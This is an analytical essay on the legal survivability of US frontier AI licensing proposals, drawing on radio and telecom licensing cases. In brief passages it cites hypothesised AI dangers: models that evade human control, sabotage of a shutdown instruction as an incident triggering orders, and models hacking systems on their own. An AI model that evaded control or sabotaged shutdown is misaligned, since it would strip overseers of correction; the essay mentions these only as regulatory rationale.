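# Can licensing of frontier AI models survive constitutional and competition lawsuits?

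## What a frontier model licence is and who could sue over it

A frontier model licence is a government permission that a developer must hold before it trains or releases one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Congress has not enacted such a requirement. Under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers may voluntarily let the federal government vet their most advanced systems for up to a month before public release, PBS (2026) reported. The order expressly disclaims any intent to set up mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Several members of Congress and a number of researchers want to go further, with proposals that range from filing a form to waiting for an official's approval. All of these can be called "licensing", but the differences matter in court because each design restrains different people at a different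 moment.

### Frontier models, weights and access

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train foundation models on broad data, and users can adapt them to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangers include models that help a non-expert make a biological weapon and models that evade human control.

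Legislators need a threshold they can measure before anyone knows what a model can do, so they use computing power as a proxy for its abilities. Two bills set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training: the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues thought that perhaps no model had yet been trained with that much computing power. A fixed threshold becomes outdated as better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computing power, but the House bill lets officials only raise the threshold, not lower it.

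Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that, together with its architecture and software, make it run. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through a chatbot or a programming interface (API), which lets it refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone with suitable hardware can copy, alter and run them, and the developer cannot recall them. Leaks have the same effect. When Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, users posted them on several websites within a week.

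The distinction between hosted models and open weights limits what a regulator can do after release. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill, covers firms that offer a model through an interface, a hosted service or something similar. These firms can comply with a shutdown order by cutting off access, but copies on private machines cannot be shut off centrally. A government that wants to control open weights therefore has to act before publication, when American courts are most suspicious of government restrictions on speech.

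### From filing a form to waiting for approval

Registration is the lightest design. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has paid a fee and has a current statement on file naming its owners, offices and contacts. The wording resembles that of a licence requirement, but no official decides whether to grant permission.

The same bill would also require every frontier developer to publish a report on the model before or at release, covering its intended uses and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments. The developer could redact trade secrets and security details.

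A third design requires auditors, rather than developers, to hold an approval licence. The bill would make the largest developers hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the Commerce Department licenses to judge whether a developer controls its risks adequately. The IVO would report at least every six months. An unfavourable report would not by itself stop a release, but an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

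An emergency order lets an official suspend a model that needed no prior approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must first conclude that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days and a final order at most 90, unless the Secretary renews the final order. The AI Kill Switch Act gives a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, but only after an incident, such as sabotage of a shutdown instruction. A judge reviewing an order would therefore examine evidence of a predicted risk under the first bill and of a past incident under the second.

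The Senate bill falls somewhere between a disclosure rule and an approval rule. It would bar developers from releasing a model unless they take part in an Energy Department testing programme and hand over materials on request, potentially including the weights. The department would report on the risks it found, but nothing in the bill lets it refuse permission, so a developer could lawfully release a model the day after a damning report.

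An approval licence for release closes that gap. Anderljung and colleagues described a version in which a developer would have to show compliance with set safety standards before widely deploying a new model. An approval licence for training moves the decision earlier. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes a "Training Authorization", which a firm would need before training above a computing threshold. The firm would submit the model's details, a timeline, estimates of how its abilities would grow and proof of security measures, then wait for the regulator's consent. During training, the regulator and the firm would draw up the requirements that the finished model must meet. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the gating of training, of weight release and of API access separately, which is useful because a court might view the three quite differently.

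### Why some people want approval in advance

Licensing of frontier models is usually compared with the approval of medicines. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made firms submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The Food and Drug Administration at first had only 60 days to object. Amendments in 1962 gave it 180 days and required trials of effectiveness.

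Aviation is Salvador's other model. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design before airlines may fly it, and Salvador, writing in 2024, counted two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. A collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. The low death count before then also reflects pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation, so it is weak evidence for what approval alone can achieve.

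For AI, the argument is that fines come too late when the harm is very large or the weights are already public. Anderljung and colleagues add a reason to start at training, which is that models can be stolen or used internally before release. But they also held that only the highest-risk activities would justify licences, warned that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and conceded that nobody yet had a comprehensive set of tests for dangerous abilities. Salvador also lists the lack of reliable tests among the main obstacles. Without a clear test, the licensing official has a great deal of discretion, and plaintiffs attack discretion over who may publish.

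### The likely plaintiffs

The obvious plaintiff is a large developer whose application an official has refused or delayed. It would claim that the licence restrains speech in violation of the First Amendment, that the agency exceeded the power Congress gave it, and that the agency denied it due process by not giving it a fair hearing. Such a company may not want to sue, however. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both appear on Salvador's list of public supporters of approval regulation, and a costly licence can protect the firms that already hold one from competition.

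A start-up has the opposite incentive. If a licence kept it out of the market through refusal, delay or price, it would be an excluded entrant. It would argue that the rule draws an irrational line or protects its established rivals, and it might add an antitrust claim if those rivals helped run the scheme. Drafters can reduce this risk by exempting smaller firms. The registration duty in the FRONTIER Act applies only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and a sponsor quoted by Rep. Obernolte's office described the bill as aimed at a handful of companies and not at start-ups. A firm below those thresholds would have no registration duty to challenge, but it would still owe the public report if it trained a model above the computing threshold.

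Companies, universities and individuals that publish open weights would bring the most direct free-speech claim, that the government is requiring permission to publish. They would also lose the most under a release licence, because they cannot win approval by offering to monitor users or withdraw the model later.

Customers could also sue, for instance a hospital or software firm whose work depends on a model that an order has taken offline. The First Amendment protects people who receive speech as well as speakers, so a customer could claim a right to receive the model's output. The customer could also challenge the order as unlawful agency action.

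A state would sue to defend its authority to regulate AI. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. A state with such a law might argue that Congress exceeded its powers or that the ban does not cover its statute. States can also be sued over their own licensing laws.

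### How hard a court looks

American courts review laws at three main levels. Under rational basis review, the usual standard for economic regulation, a law stands if it is rationally connected to any legitimate purpose, and the challenger must disprove every justification the court can conceive of. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must instead prove that the law serves an important interest and, in speech cases, that it does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. Under strict scrutiny, which courts generally apply to laws that single out speech for its content, the government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the narrowest workable means.

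Much of the litigation would therefore concern whether a licence regulates business or speech. A requirement to guard weights against theft resembles ordinary business regulation. If the government refused a licence because of what a model might tell its users, the developer would probably ask the court to apply strict scrutiny. If the court also treated the refusal as a prior restraint, a government bar on expression before it happens, it would apply a further presumption against the government.

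The scope of a challenge matters as much as the level of review. A facial challenge attacks a whole statute, while an as-applied challenge attacks its use against one plaintiff. Outside speech cases, a facial challenger usually has to show that the statute has no valid application. In speech cases, it is enough to show that the unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with the constitutional ones. But in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent back two challenges to state social media laws because the lower courts had not considered the laws' full range of applications. A facial challenge to a licensing statute that covers internal use, API access and published weights would face the same difficulty.

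### Getting into court, and staying there

Standing is the right to bring a case. A plaintiff needs a concrete injury, a link between the injury and the defendant's conduct, and a remedy the court can give. A company regulated by a rule usually meets these requirements easily. It can sue without first applying for a licence if the statute gives an official unbounded discretion over expression, as the Supreme Court held in a 1988 case about newspaper-rack permits. Third parties have more difficulty. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court held that two states and several social media users lacked standing because they could not trace the platforms' moderation decisions to pressure from federal officials. A customer who lost access to a model because its developer "voluntarily" withdrew it would have to overcome that precedent.

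Lawsuits take years, so many plaintiffs first seek a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks a law while the case proceeds. The judge weighs the likelihood of success, irreparable harm, the balance of hardships and the public interest. Elon Musk's company xAI recently failed to get an injunction against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the generation of realistic intimate body parts absent from the original image. The ban carries penalties of $500,000 per violation from 1 August 2026, and xAI sued on 27 July. The judge refused the injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law's passage and had shown no irreparable harm, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* on the case tracker AI Challenge Watch. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported that he also found "without hesitation" that the balance favoured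 the state. xAI filed a notice of appeal the same day.

Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticised the ruling for treating a loss of First Amendment rights as reparable. The criticism has some support, since a plurality of the Supreme Court wrote in 1976 that losing those freedoms even briefly is irreparable injury. The criticised ruling was an early decision by one trial judge on a ban aimed at sexual images, and it applies poorly to a licence for general-purpose models. A developer could still learn from it to sue as soon as a statute passes.

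Mootness ends a case when nothing remains to decide. A 45-day emergency order will normally expire before a court of appeals hears argument. Judges can still decide the case if the dispute is likely to recur and would always end too soon to be reviewed. An agency that drops a policy during a lawsuit has to show that it will not bring the policy back.

If a plaintiff wins on one clause, severability determines whether the others survive. Courts generally presume that they do, provided the remainder can work alone and Congress would have wanted it to. The FRONTIER Act has no severability clause, but that does not settle the question. A court could strike the verifier requirement and keep incident reporting, but this would remove one source of warning for emergency orders.

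Rulings also differ in whom they bind or protect. A trial court's decision binds the parties, a federal appeals court's precedent binds the trial courts in its circuit, and the Supreme Court's precedent binds every court on federal questions. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), trial judges generally cannot use an injunction to protect people outside the lawsuit, so a start-up that wins an injunction may be the only company it protects. The Court left open whether judges can still set aside an agency rule for everyone.

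### Statutes, state laws and executive orders

A challenger to a federal statute would rely on the Bill of Rights and the separation of powers, including the nondelegation doctrine, which forbids Congress to hand over its lawmaking power without an intelligible principle to guide its use. The federal doctrine does not restrain state legislatures. Challengers could also contest a state licensing law under the First Amendment, or argue that federal law displaces it or that it unduly burdens interstate commerce.

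An executive order must be authorized by a statute or the Constitution. The Supreme Court rejected President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 because he had neither source of authority. Agencies that carry out an order must also follow the statutes on administrative procedure. A later president can revoke the order, which may moot a lawsuit against it. The order of June 2026 is voluntary, so a plaintiff would first have to prove that it compels developers in practice.

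## Radio licences and the "public interest" standard, 1912 to 1969

Radio was the first communications medium Congress placed under a general licensing law, and several of the claims a frontier developer could bring against a licence first reached the courts in radio cases. The government lost the early cases because Congress had given the licensing official too little power. After Congress rewrote the law in 1927, the government won on both delegation and free speech, largely because two stations using the same frequency in the same place drown each other out.

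### A licence the Secretary could not refuse

The Radio Act of 1912 made it a crime to transmit across state lines without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, Congress had wireless telegraphy in mind. For some years there were more than enough frequencies for everyone. Each licence also had to let the President close the station in time of war, public peril or disaster, a power similar to the emergency orders in today's AI bills.

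The licence of Intercity Radio, a wireless telegraph company in New York, expired in November 1921. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, refused to issue a new one because he could not find a wavelength on which the station would avoid interfering with others. Intercity asked for a writ of mandamus, a court order that compels an official to perform a duty, and won. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923), Justice Van Orsdel wrote for the appeals court in Washington that Hoover could choose the wavelength likely to cause the least interference but had to issue the licence. The opinion relied on a House committee report that described the licensing scheme as a way of counting stations, much like the papers the government issued to 25,000 merchant ships.

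Three years later the Secretary lost control of the wavelengths as well. Zenith, a radio company near Chicago, had a licence to broadcast for two hours on Thursday nights, and only if General Electric's Denver station did not want the slot. It broadcast at other times on a wavelength it had no permission to use, and the government prosecuted. In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation*, Judge Wilkerson (1926) found for the company because Congress had written its own regulations into the statute and had withheld the power to add more. He also asked what "test or standard" Congress had set to control the Secretary's choice if the Act did let the Secretary divide up the hours.

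In July 1926 the acting Attorney General concluded that Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, had no authority over stations' frequencies, transmitting power or hours. The next day Hoover stopped trying to regulate the stations and asked them to regulate themselves. Over the following seven months almost 200 new stations went on the air on whatever frequencies they liked, and older stations raised their power at will.

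The registration duty in the FRONTIER Act resembles the 1912 scheme. If the Commerce Department refused to accept a complete statement from a developer it considered dangerous, the developer could ask for the kind of order Intercity won. If the department instead added its own safety condition and prosecuted a breach, the developer could cite *Zenith*. Neither ruling prevents Congress from granting a power to refuse, but an agency cannot read one into a filing requirement.

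Congress granted that power in the Radio Act of 1927. The Act created a five-member Federal Radio Commission, which could grant limited-term licences if the "public convenience, interest, or necessity" would be served, and denied it any power of censorship. The Communications Act of 1934 passed the same standard to a new body, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

Congress could have used property rights instead of licences to stop radio interference. In late 1926 an Illinois judge protected the *Chicago Tribune*'s station from a newcomer on a nearby frequency, reasoning that the older station had acquired something like a property right. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, still faults Congress for choosing licences over ownership. The courts that later upheld licensing seldom discussed the alternative.

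### How loose a standard Congress may set

Wilkerson's question about a test or standard falls under the nondelegation doctrine, which the Supreme Court gave its modern form in *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928). Congress had let the President raise or lower a tariff by up to half to equalise the cost of production at home and abroad. President Coolidge used the power to raise the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six, and an importer sued. Chief Justice Taft upheld the statute because Congress had laid down an "intelligible principle" for the President to follow. The test requires Congress to state a policy that an official can apply and a court can use to check the result, but it leaves the official a good deal of judgment.

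The standard "public convenience, interest, or necessity" gives much less guidance than a comparison of production costs. The U.S. Supreme Court considered the phrase in *Federal Radio Commission v. Nelson Bros.* (1933). A station in Gary, Indiana, had asked for the frequency that two Chicago stations shared. The Commission agreed and shut down both Chicago stations, although one employed 55 people and had cost its owner almost $350,000. The Commission found that the Gary station served steelworkers from dozens of countries whom no other station reached well, and that Chicago listeners could hear similar programmes elsewhere. It also found that Illinois had more than its share of stations under Congress's quota.

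Chief Justice Hughes held that the standard did not confer unlimited power, because judges had to read it in light of the nature of radio transmission, the quality of the service and the statutory duty to distribute stations fairly between states. He added that the owners had invested subject to Congress's power to regulate. Their licences were temporary and had expressly reserved the Commission's right to decide for Gary, so the ruling gives less support for revoking an unconditional licence halfway through its term.

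Two years later the Court struck down delegations for the first time, in two cases about the National Industrial Recovery Act, a central New Deal statute. *Panama Refining v. Ryan* (1935) concerned a clause that let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced in excess of state quotas. Congress had not said when the President should impose the ban, what facts would justify it or whether he had to impose one. *Schechter Poultry v. United States* (1935) concerned "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, which trade associations could draft and the President could turn into criminal law. The Court ruled unanimously for a Brooklyn poultry firm convicted under one such code. It objected to the breadth of the codes' subject matter and the absence of formal hearings and findings, and it rejected the idea that Congress could let an industry make its own laws.

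The radio standard survived these decisions. In 1941 the FCC announced that it would refuse licences to stations whose contracts with the national networks contained certain terms, such as a promise never to carry another network's programmes. The networks argued in *NBC v. United States* (1943) that a "public interest" standard broad enough to cover such contracts was an unconstitutional delegation. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument in a paragraph and cited *Panama Refining* only for comparison. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Act's purpose and context supplied a standard that the words alone did not.

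Radio's context did give the "public interest" standard a good deal of meaning. The Act covered one industry and had a recognisable aim, the best use of a limited number of channels for listeners. There were more applicants than channels, so somebody had to choose among them, and Congress could not make thousands of such choices itself. The Commission also had to build a record that judges could examine. Before issuing the network rules, it held 73 days of hearings and heard 96 witnesses. The President had not needed to build any such record before banning oil shipments.

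A bare "public interest" standard would be a weaker basis for licensing AI models than it was for radio. Decades of argument about interference and local service gave the phrase its meaning in radio, and nothing comparable would limit an official deciding whether a new model should exist. A statute that tied licensing to a defined catastrophic risk and required findings and a hearing would give more guidance than the standard the Court upheld in 1943. *Schechter* is more of a threat to a scheme in which leading developers write binding safety rules for the whole industry and an official merely signs them. After *Schechter*, the Court struck down no delegation to a public official for the rest of the twentieth century. A majority still applied the intelligible principle test in 2025, although several justices want a stricter one.

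The Court in *NBC* also had to decide what Congress had authorised, and it split five to two on that question. Justice Murphy, dissenting, accepted that somebody had to ration the airwaves, but objected that the Commission was using its power over individual stations to reorganise a whole industry. He thought a subject of that importance required explicit words from Congress. His argument lost in 1943, but it closely resembles the modern major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority for decisions of vast economic or political weight. It would now be a serious objection to any agency's attempt to base AI licensing on a general statute.

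### Stations that lost their licences over their programmes

The 1927 Act banned censorship, yet the Commission soon closed stations because of what they had broadcast. KFKB, in Milford, Kansas, belonged to John Brinkley, who read letters from sick listeners on air and prescribed numbered remedies without examining the patients. Pharmacists sold the remedies and paid him a share. The Commission refused to renew the licence in 1930, and the appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal the next year. The judges reasoned that censorship meant inspecting a programme before broadcast, whereas the Commission had only reviewed the station's past conduct.

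The second case was harder because it involved opinions. Robert Shuler, a Los Angeles minister, used his church's station to attack Catholics, Jews, judges and city officials. In *Trinity Methodist Church, South v. Federal Radio Com'n* (1932), the same court upheld the refusal to renew the station's licence. It quoted the traditional rule that a publisher may print what he pleases and take the consequences afterwards, and cited *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court had refused to let a state shut down a scandal-mongering newspaper. But it held that withholding a licence from a station that had broadcast defamatory and untrue matter was "not a denial of the freedom of speech" but ordinary regulation by Congress.

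Under that reasoning, a licence turns punishment for past speech into a ban on future speech. A newspaper publisher in Shuler's position would have faced libel suits but kept publishing. Any AI licence that must be renewed, or that a developer needs again for each new model, carries the same risk, because an official who disliked the last model's answers could object to the next one.

The networks also raised the First Amendment in *NBC*. Frankfurter answered that if refusing a licence violated free speech, every disappointed applicant would have a constitutional claim and nobody could run a licensing system. He said radio differed from other kinds of expression because it "inherently is not available to all". But he added that Congress had not told the Commission to choose applicants by their political, economic or social views, and that the issue would have been "wholly different" if it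 had.

### *Red Lion* and the scarcity argument

The fullest defence of broadcast regulation arose from a dispute over a fifteen-minute programme. On 27 November 1964 WGCB, a Pennsylvania station owned by the Red Lion Broadcasting Company, carried a talk by the evangelist Billy James Hargis attacking Fred Cook, the author of a critical book about Senator Barry Goldwater. Hargis said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges and that Cook had then worked for a Communist-affiliated publication. Cook demanded free time to reply, and the FCC ordered the station to provide it under the fairness doctrine, which required broadcasters to cover public issues and present each side fairly. The FCC then wrote more detailed rules on personal attacks and political editorials, which an appeals court struck down.

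In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld both the order and the rules, without dissent. Justice White reasoned that if a hundred people want to broadcast and there are only ten frequencies, the government has to turn ninety away or nobody will be heard. No one could therefore have a right to a broadcasting licence comparable to the right to speak or print. Because the ten licensees had no better constitutional claim than the ninety others, the government could require them to act as trustees for those others, including by giving people they had attacked time to reply. The Court put the rights of viewers and listeners before those of broadcasters.

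The broadcasters replied that frequencies were no longer scarce. White answered that new uses had grown as fast as new technology. In the ten largest television markets, broadcasters had taken or applied for every commercial channel in the most desirable band, though in the hundred largest markets 84 channels in the newer ultra-high-frequency band were still free. He also argued that even with a few empty channels, newcomers would not be on an equal footing, because established stations owed their audiences and network ties to an early grant from the government.

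The holding was narrower than the opinion's language. White wrote that the case did not involve the government refusing to let a station carry a programme or air its own views, or an official opinion dominating the airwaves, and that such cases would raise more serious First Amendment issues. The FCC had made a station add speech. A licence requirement for frontier models would stop developers from releasing a model without approval, which is much closer to the cases White set aside.

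### Judges and regulators lose faith in scarcity

In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply to newspaper criticism, although FCC rules imposed a similar duty on radio stations. Robert Bork, then an appeals judge, argued in a 1986 opinion that scarcity cannot explain why one medium has weaker rights than another, because all economic goods are scarce, including newsprint and printing presses.

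The Supreme Court acknowledged the criticism in a 1984 footnote, but said it would not reconsider its approach without some signal from Congress or the FCC that technology had advanced. The FCC sent one in 1987, when it abandoned the fairness doctrine and declared that scarcity no longer justified a different standard for broadcasters. *Comments to FCC Regarding Statutory Equal Opportunities Requirements* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, presents that declaration as the signal the Court had requested. In 2000 an appeals court ordered the FCC to repeal the two rules upheld in *Red Lion* because the agency had failed to justify keeping them.

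In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court declined to apply the scarcity argument to cable television, which had no comparable limit on channels. The government argued that cable operators controlled the only wire into most homes. The Court replied that a failure in a speech market did not by itself justify broadcast-style review, though it did apply intermediate scrutiny to the rule that made operators carry local stations. Three years later, in *Reno v. ACLU*, it held that the internet was not a scarce medium. Justice Thomas wrote in 2009 that he was open to reconsidering *Red Lion*, but no majority has done so. In 2014 the Court declined to hear a case about advertising on public television in which the petition, reproduced by JD Supra, asked it to overrule *Red Lion*.

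The dispute has revived because the FCC has again taken an interest in what broadcasters air. The National Association of Broadcasters, whose industry wants *Red Lion* overruled, predicted in its *July 2026 Equal Opportunities Reply Comments* that the Court would probably do so if asked. Lisa Zycherman, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Red Lion Should Be Overturned by Legal Challenge or Congressional Action*, accepted that the government must prevent interference but objected to the content rules that grew out of the public interest standard. On the other side, a contributor to The Regulatory Review's *No Need for the Supreme Court to Revisit the Fairness Doctrine* pointed out that *Red Lion* belongs to a long line of cases that began well before 1969. Overruling it would leave open how much of *NBC* should also be overruled.

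Even under *Red Lion*, officials' power over broadcast licences is limited. On 25 November 2026 a federal judge stopped the FCC's early review of the licences of ABC's own stations. The agency had justified the review by accusing ABC of "invidious" diversity practices, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *COURT RULING HALTS FCC EARLY LICENSE REVIEW OF ABC STATIONS* (2026), but ABC persuaded the judge that the real motive was retaliation for protected speech. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal judge blocks FCC from threatening ABC* (2026) reported that the judge called it "not a close case". The injunction is preliminary, but it fits Frankfurter's reservation of 1943. An AI developer whose licence was put under unusual review after it criticised the government could make the same claim, and could win without overturning the licensing statute.

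### Scarce chips as a substitute for scarce frequencies

A supporter of AI licensing who wanted the lenient review of *Red Lion* would need to identify a scarce resource comparable to radio frequencies. Model weights don't qualify, because copying them takes nothing from anyone else. Publishing one model doesn't stop others from working, so the government does not have to silence one developer to let another be heard.

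The chips that train models are a better candidate for comparison with scarce radio channels. Processors that one firm is using are unavailable to others, and the largest training runs need enormous numbers of them. But manufacturers make and sell chips, usually to the highest bidders. The government did not give today's leading developers their computing power the way it gave early broadcasters their channels. The shortage is economic, like the high cost of starting a newspaper, which defenders of Florida's right-of-reply law cited without success in *Tornillo*.

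In the last footnote of *Red Lion*, White declined to decide whether economic scarcity could justify similar rules where the FCC itself licensed no more stations than the market would support. A court could perhaps extend the scarcity argument to chips, but *Turner* makes that unlikely, and the argument would support the wrong remedy anyway. Scarcity justified making licence holders share with people who had been shut out. Applied to chips, it would support a rule that large cloud companies must rent computing time to smaller developers, whereas a safety licence would normally reduce the number of people who can train a model.

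The scarcity argument for licensing is strongest where the government itself rations the resource. If a public supercomputer had room for ten projects and a hundred teams applied, officials would have to refuse ninety, and they could prefer teams with better safety plans. The scheme would apply only to developers who wanted to use public machines.

### Catastrophe as a substitute for interference

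Scarcity explained why the government had to choose among speakers, but the immediate harm in 1926 was interference. Supporters of AI licensing can argue that a dangerous model likewise harms people who never agreed to the risk. White's comparison of broadcasters to sound truck operators, whose right to speak does not include a right to drown out everyone else, gives them some support.

Unlike most AI risks, radio interference does not depend on the message, since a sermon and a dance band jam a neighbouring signal equally well. A model that breaks into computer systems on its own also does damage whatever views it expresses, so containment rules could resemble rules against interference. The comparison fails where officials fear what a model will tell its users, such as how to make a pathogen.

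The other feature is proof of harm. By 1927 Congress had seen nearly 200 new stations disrupt reception in seven months, and any listener could hear the interference. An approval licence for AI would rest mainly on forecasts of harms that have not yet happened. Courts do not require the government to wait for a disaster, but in *Turner* the justices wanted evidence that the harms were real and that the rule would reduce them. In *Red Lion*, White had also given forecasts little weight, dismissing as speculative the broadcasters' prediction that the rules would frighten them into silence.

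Courts applied a lower level of scrutiny to radio because of interference, but a risk of mass death from AI would only help the government pass strict scrutiny. A developer could still point to narrower measures, such as security rules, incident reports or an emergency order limited to one model.

A court might instead decide that training or selling a model is not speech. The government would then not need another justification to replace scarcity, just as it needs none to license drugs or aircraft. *Nelson Bros.* and *NBC* would still support a broad grant of power to the licensing agency, and developers would have to rely on arguments about delegation, statutory authority and fair procedure.

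## Telecom applicants and rivals who were shut out, 1940 to 2023

American communications licensing shut out many firms, and some of them sued successfully over unfair procedure, missing findings or free speech. The winners usually got a hearing or a chance to bid, but seldom a licence and almost never money. The firms that lost most heavily were Chinese state-owned carriers, against which the FCC had made detailed findings about national security.

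### A rival's lost income

In January 1936 the *Telegraph Herald*, a newspaper in Dubuque, Iowa, applied to the FCC for permission to build a radio station. Sanders Brothers ran station WKBB across the Mississippi in East Dubuque, Illinois, and wanted to move it into Dubuque. The company objected that the town had too little advertising for two stations. WKBB was already losing money, and more than half the advertisers the newspaper was counting on had bought airtime there. The FCC granted both applications anyway. An appeals court set aside the newspaper's permit because the FCC had made no finding on the harm to Sanders.

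The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower court in *FCC v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940). Justice Roberts wrote that Congress had left broadcasting open to competition and meant the Communications Act to protect the public, not licence holders. He reasoned that if a rival's losses justified refusing a licence, the FCC would be creating monopolies without control over their prices. The FCC could still consider competition when it might harm listeners, for instance by forcing two struggling stations to close.

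The FCC also argued that a firm with no right to protection from competition had no right to appeal. The Court disagreed, because the Act let anyone "aggrieved" by a licensing decision appeal. Roberts suggested that a rival facing financial loss might be the only party with enough at stake to challenge the FCC's legal errors in court. Sanders could therefore raise any relevant question of law, but its lost income was not a reason to cancel the permit.

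Under a similar statute, an agency could not refuse an AI start-up a licence merely because established developers would lose customers. But those developers could delay the start-up's launch by appealing against its licence on other grounds, such as inadequate safety findings. The start-up also could not treat the licence as a secure asset. Roberts wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that nobody acquires "anything in the nature of a property right" from a broadcasting licence, and a federal appeals court quoted that sentence in 2026 in *Ligado Networks v. United States*.

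### Two applicants for one frequency

Both stations could operate in Dubuque, but in western Michigan two applicants wanted the same frequency. In March 1944 the Fetzer Broadcasting Company applied to build a station in Grand Rapids on 1230 kilocycles. In May the Ashbacker Radio Corporation asked to move its Muskegon station to 1230. The FCC found that the two stations would cause "intolerable interference" if both went on the air. In June it granted Fetzer's application without a hearing and, on the same day, scheduled a hearing on Ashbacker's.

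In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court held that when two genuine applications exclude each other, the FCC must hear both before it grants either. The FCC had given Fetzer a permit before hearing Ashbacker's competing application. The agency argued that Ashbacker had lost nothing, since it could still use its hearing to show that it would serve the public better. Justice Douglas rejected that argument because the Communications Act entitled applicants to a hearing before a refusal, and Ashbacker would now have to dislodge an established licence holder.

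Justice Frankfurter dissented. He thought the FCC had already compared the applications on paper, and that courts should not impose courtroom procedures on an agency that Congress had left free to choose its own methods. Ashbacker won a hearing but no assurance of getting the frequency. By 1949, when the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided *Johnston Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Communications Commission*, the FCC was sending rival applicants to a comparative hearing from the start.

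An AI start-up could seldom rely on *Ashbacker*, because approving one model does not prevent the approval of another. The ruling would matter if Congress capped the number of licences or if officials rationed time on a public supercomputer. Douglas also noted that the FCC had found no urgent need to act before a hearing and had apparently set no closing date for rival applications. An agency that found such a need or set a closing date would have a better defence.

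### MCI and the missing finding

MCI already had permission to operate when the FCC tried to stop it from selling one of its services. In 1971 the FCC had opened specialised services, such as private lines between a company's offices, to competition with AT&T, in a decision that the D.C. Circuit later reviewed. MCI began selling Execunet in 1974. The Hagley Library's *Business Services* describes it as a private-line offering that let business customers share lines to other cities by dialling a code on a touch-tone phone. AT&T complained that Execunet was ordinary long-distance calling under another name, and the FCC ordered MCI to stop selling it.

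In *MCI Telecommunications Corp. v. FCC* (1977), the D.C. Circuit overturned the order. The FCC had assumed that its 1971 decision confined MCI to private lines, but it had never found that the public interest required AT&T to keep a monopoly on ordinary long-distance calls. Without that finding, the court would not read a restriction into permits that did not contain one.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 1978. In February the FCC ruled, at AT&T's request, that AT&T did not have to connect new Execunet customers to its local networks. MCI returned to the D.C. Circuit, which made the FCC and AT&T comply with its first judgment. MCI had won the right to offer Execunet, but it needed AT&T's wires to reach customers. A start-up that wins an AI licence may similarly depend on a competitor's cloud computers.

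MCI's argument would help a licensed developer that offers an approved model in a new way, such as through an agent that acts on a user's behalf. If the licence did not restrict how the model is delivered, the agency would need to make findings before adding such a restriction. Congress could avoid this by limiting each licence to the uses it lists.

### One cable company for each district

Sanders, Ashbacker and MCI all relied on the Communications Act. Preferred Communications, a Los Angeles cable company, relied on the First Amendment.

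Los Angeles had divided itself into cable districts and allowed one operator in each. It chose operators by auction but also considered their plans for public-access channels, their affirmative action and how far local participation in ownership or management reflected the area's ethnic diversity. In 1982 it awarded the franchise for South Central Los Angeles to the only applicant. Preferred, founded the next year, asked to hang cable on the district's utility poles. The utilities said it needed a franchise, but the city told it that the district's only franchise was already taken.

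Preferred sued under the First Amendment and antitrust law. The courts threw out the antitrust claim because the city was immune, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted the free-speech claim in 1985. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that Judge Sneed compared the auction to letting officials reserve newspaper vending machines for the paper they thought "best". Goodale's *9th Circuit Case May Have Impact* highlights the judges' further worry that the city could use the selection process to discriminate covertly against an operator's views.

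The U.S. Supreme Court was more cautious in *City of Los Angeles v. Preferred Communications, Inc.* (1986). The justices unanimously agreed that a cable company engages in protected expression when it makes programmes or chooses which ones to carry. But the city had warned of 700 miles of wire, traffic delays and "a permanent visual blight", which Preferred called speculation. The city replied that it needed no evidence to justify an ordinary economic rule. Justice Rehnquist wrote that courts do not normally apply this lenient standard to a plausible First Amendment challenge, and the Court sent the case back for a trial of the facts.

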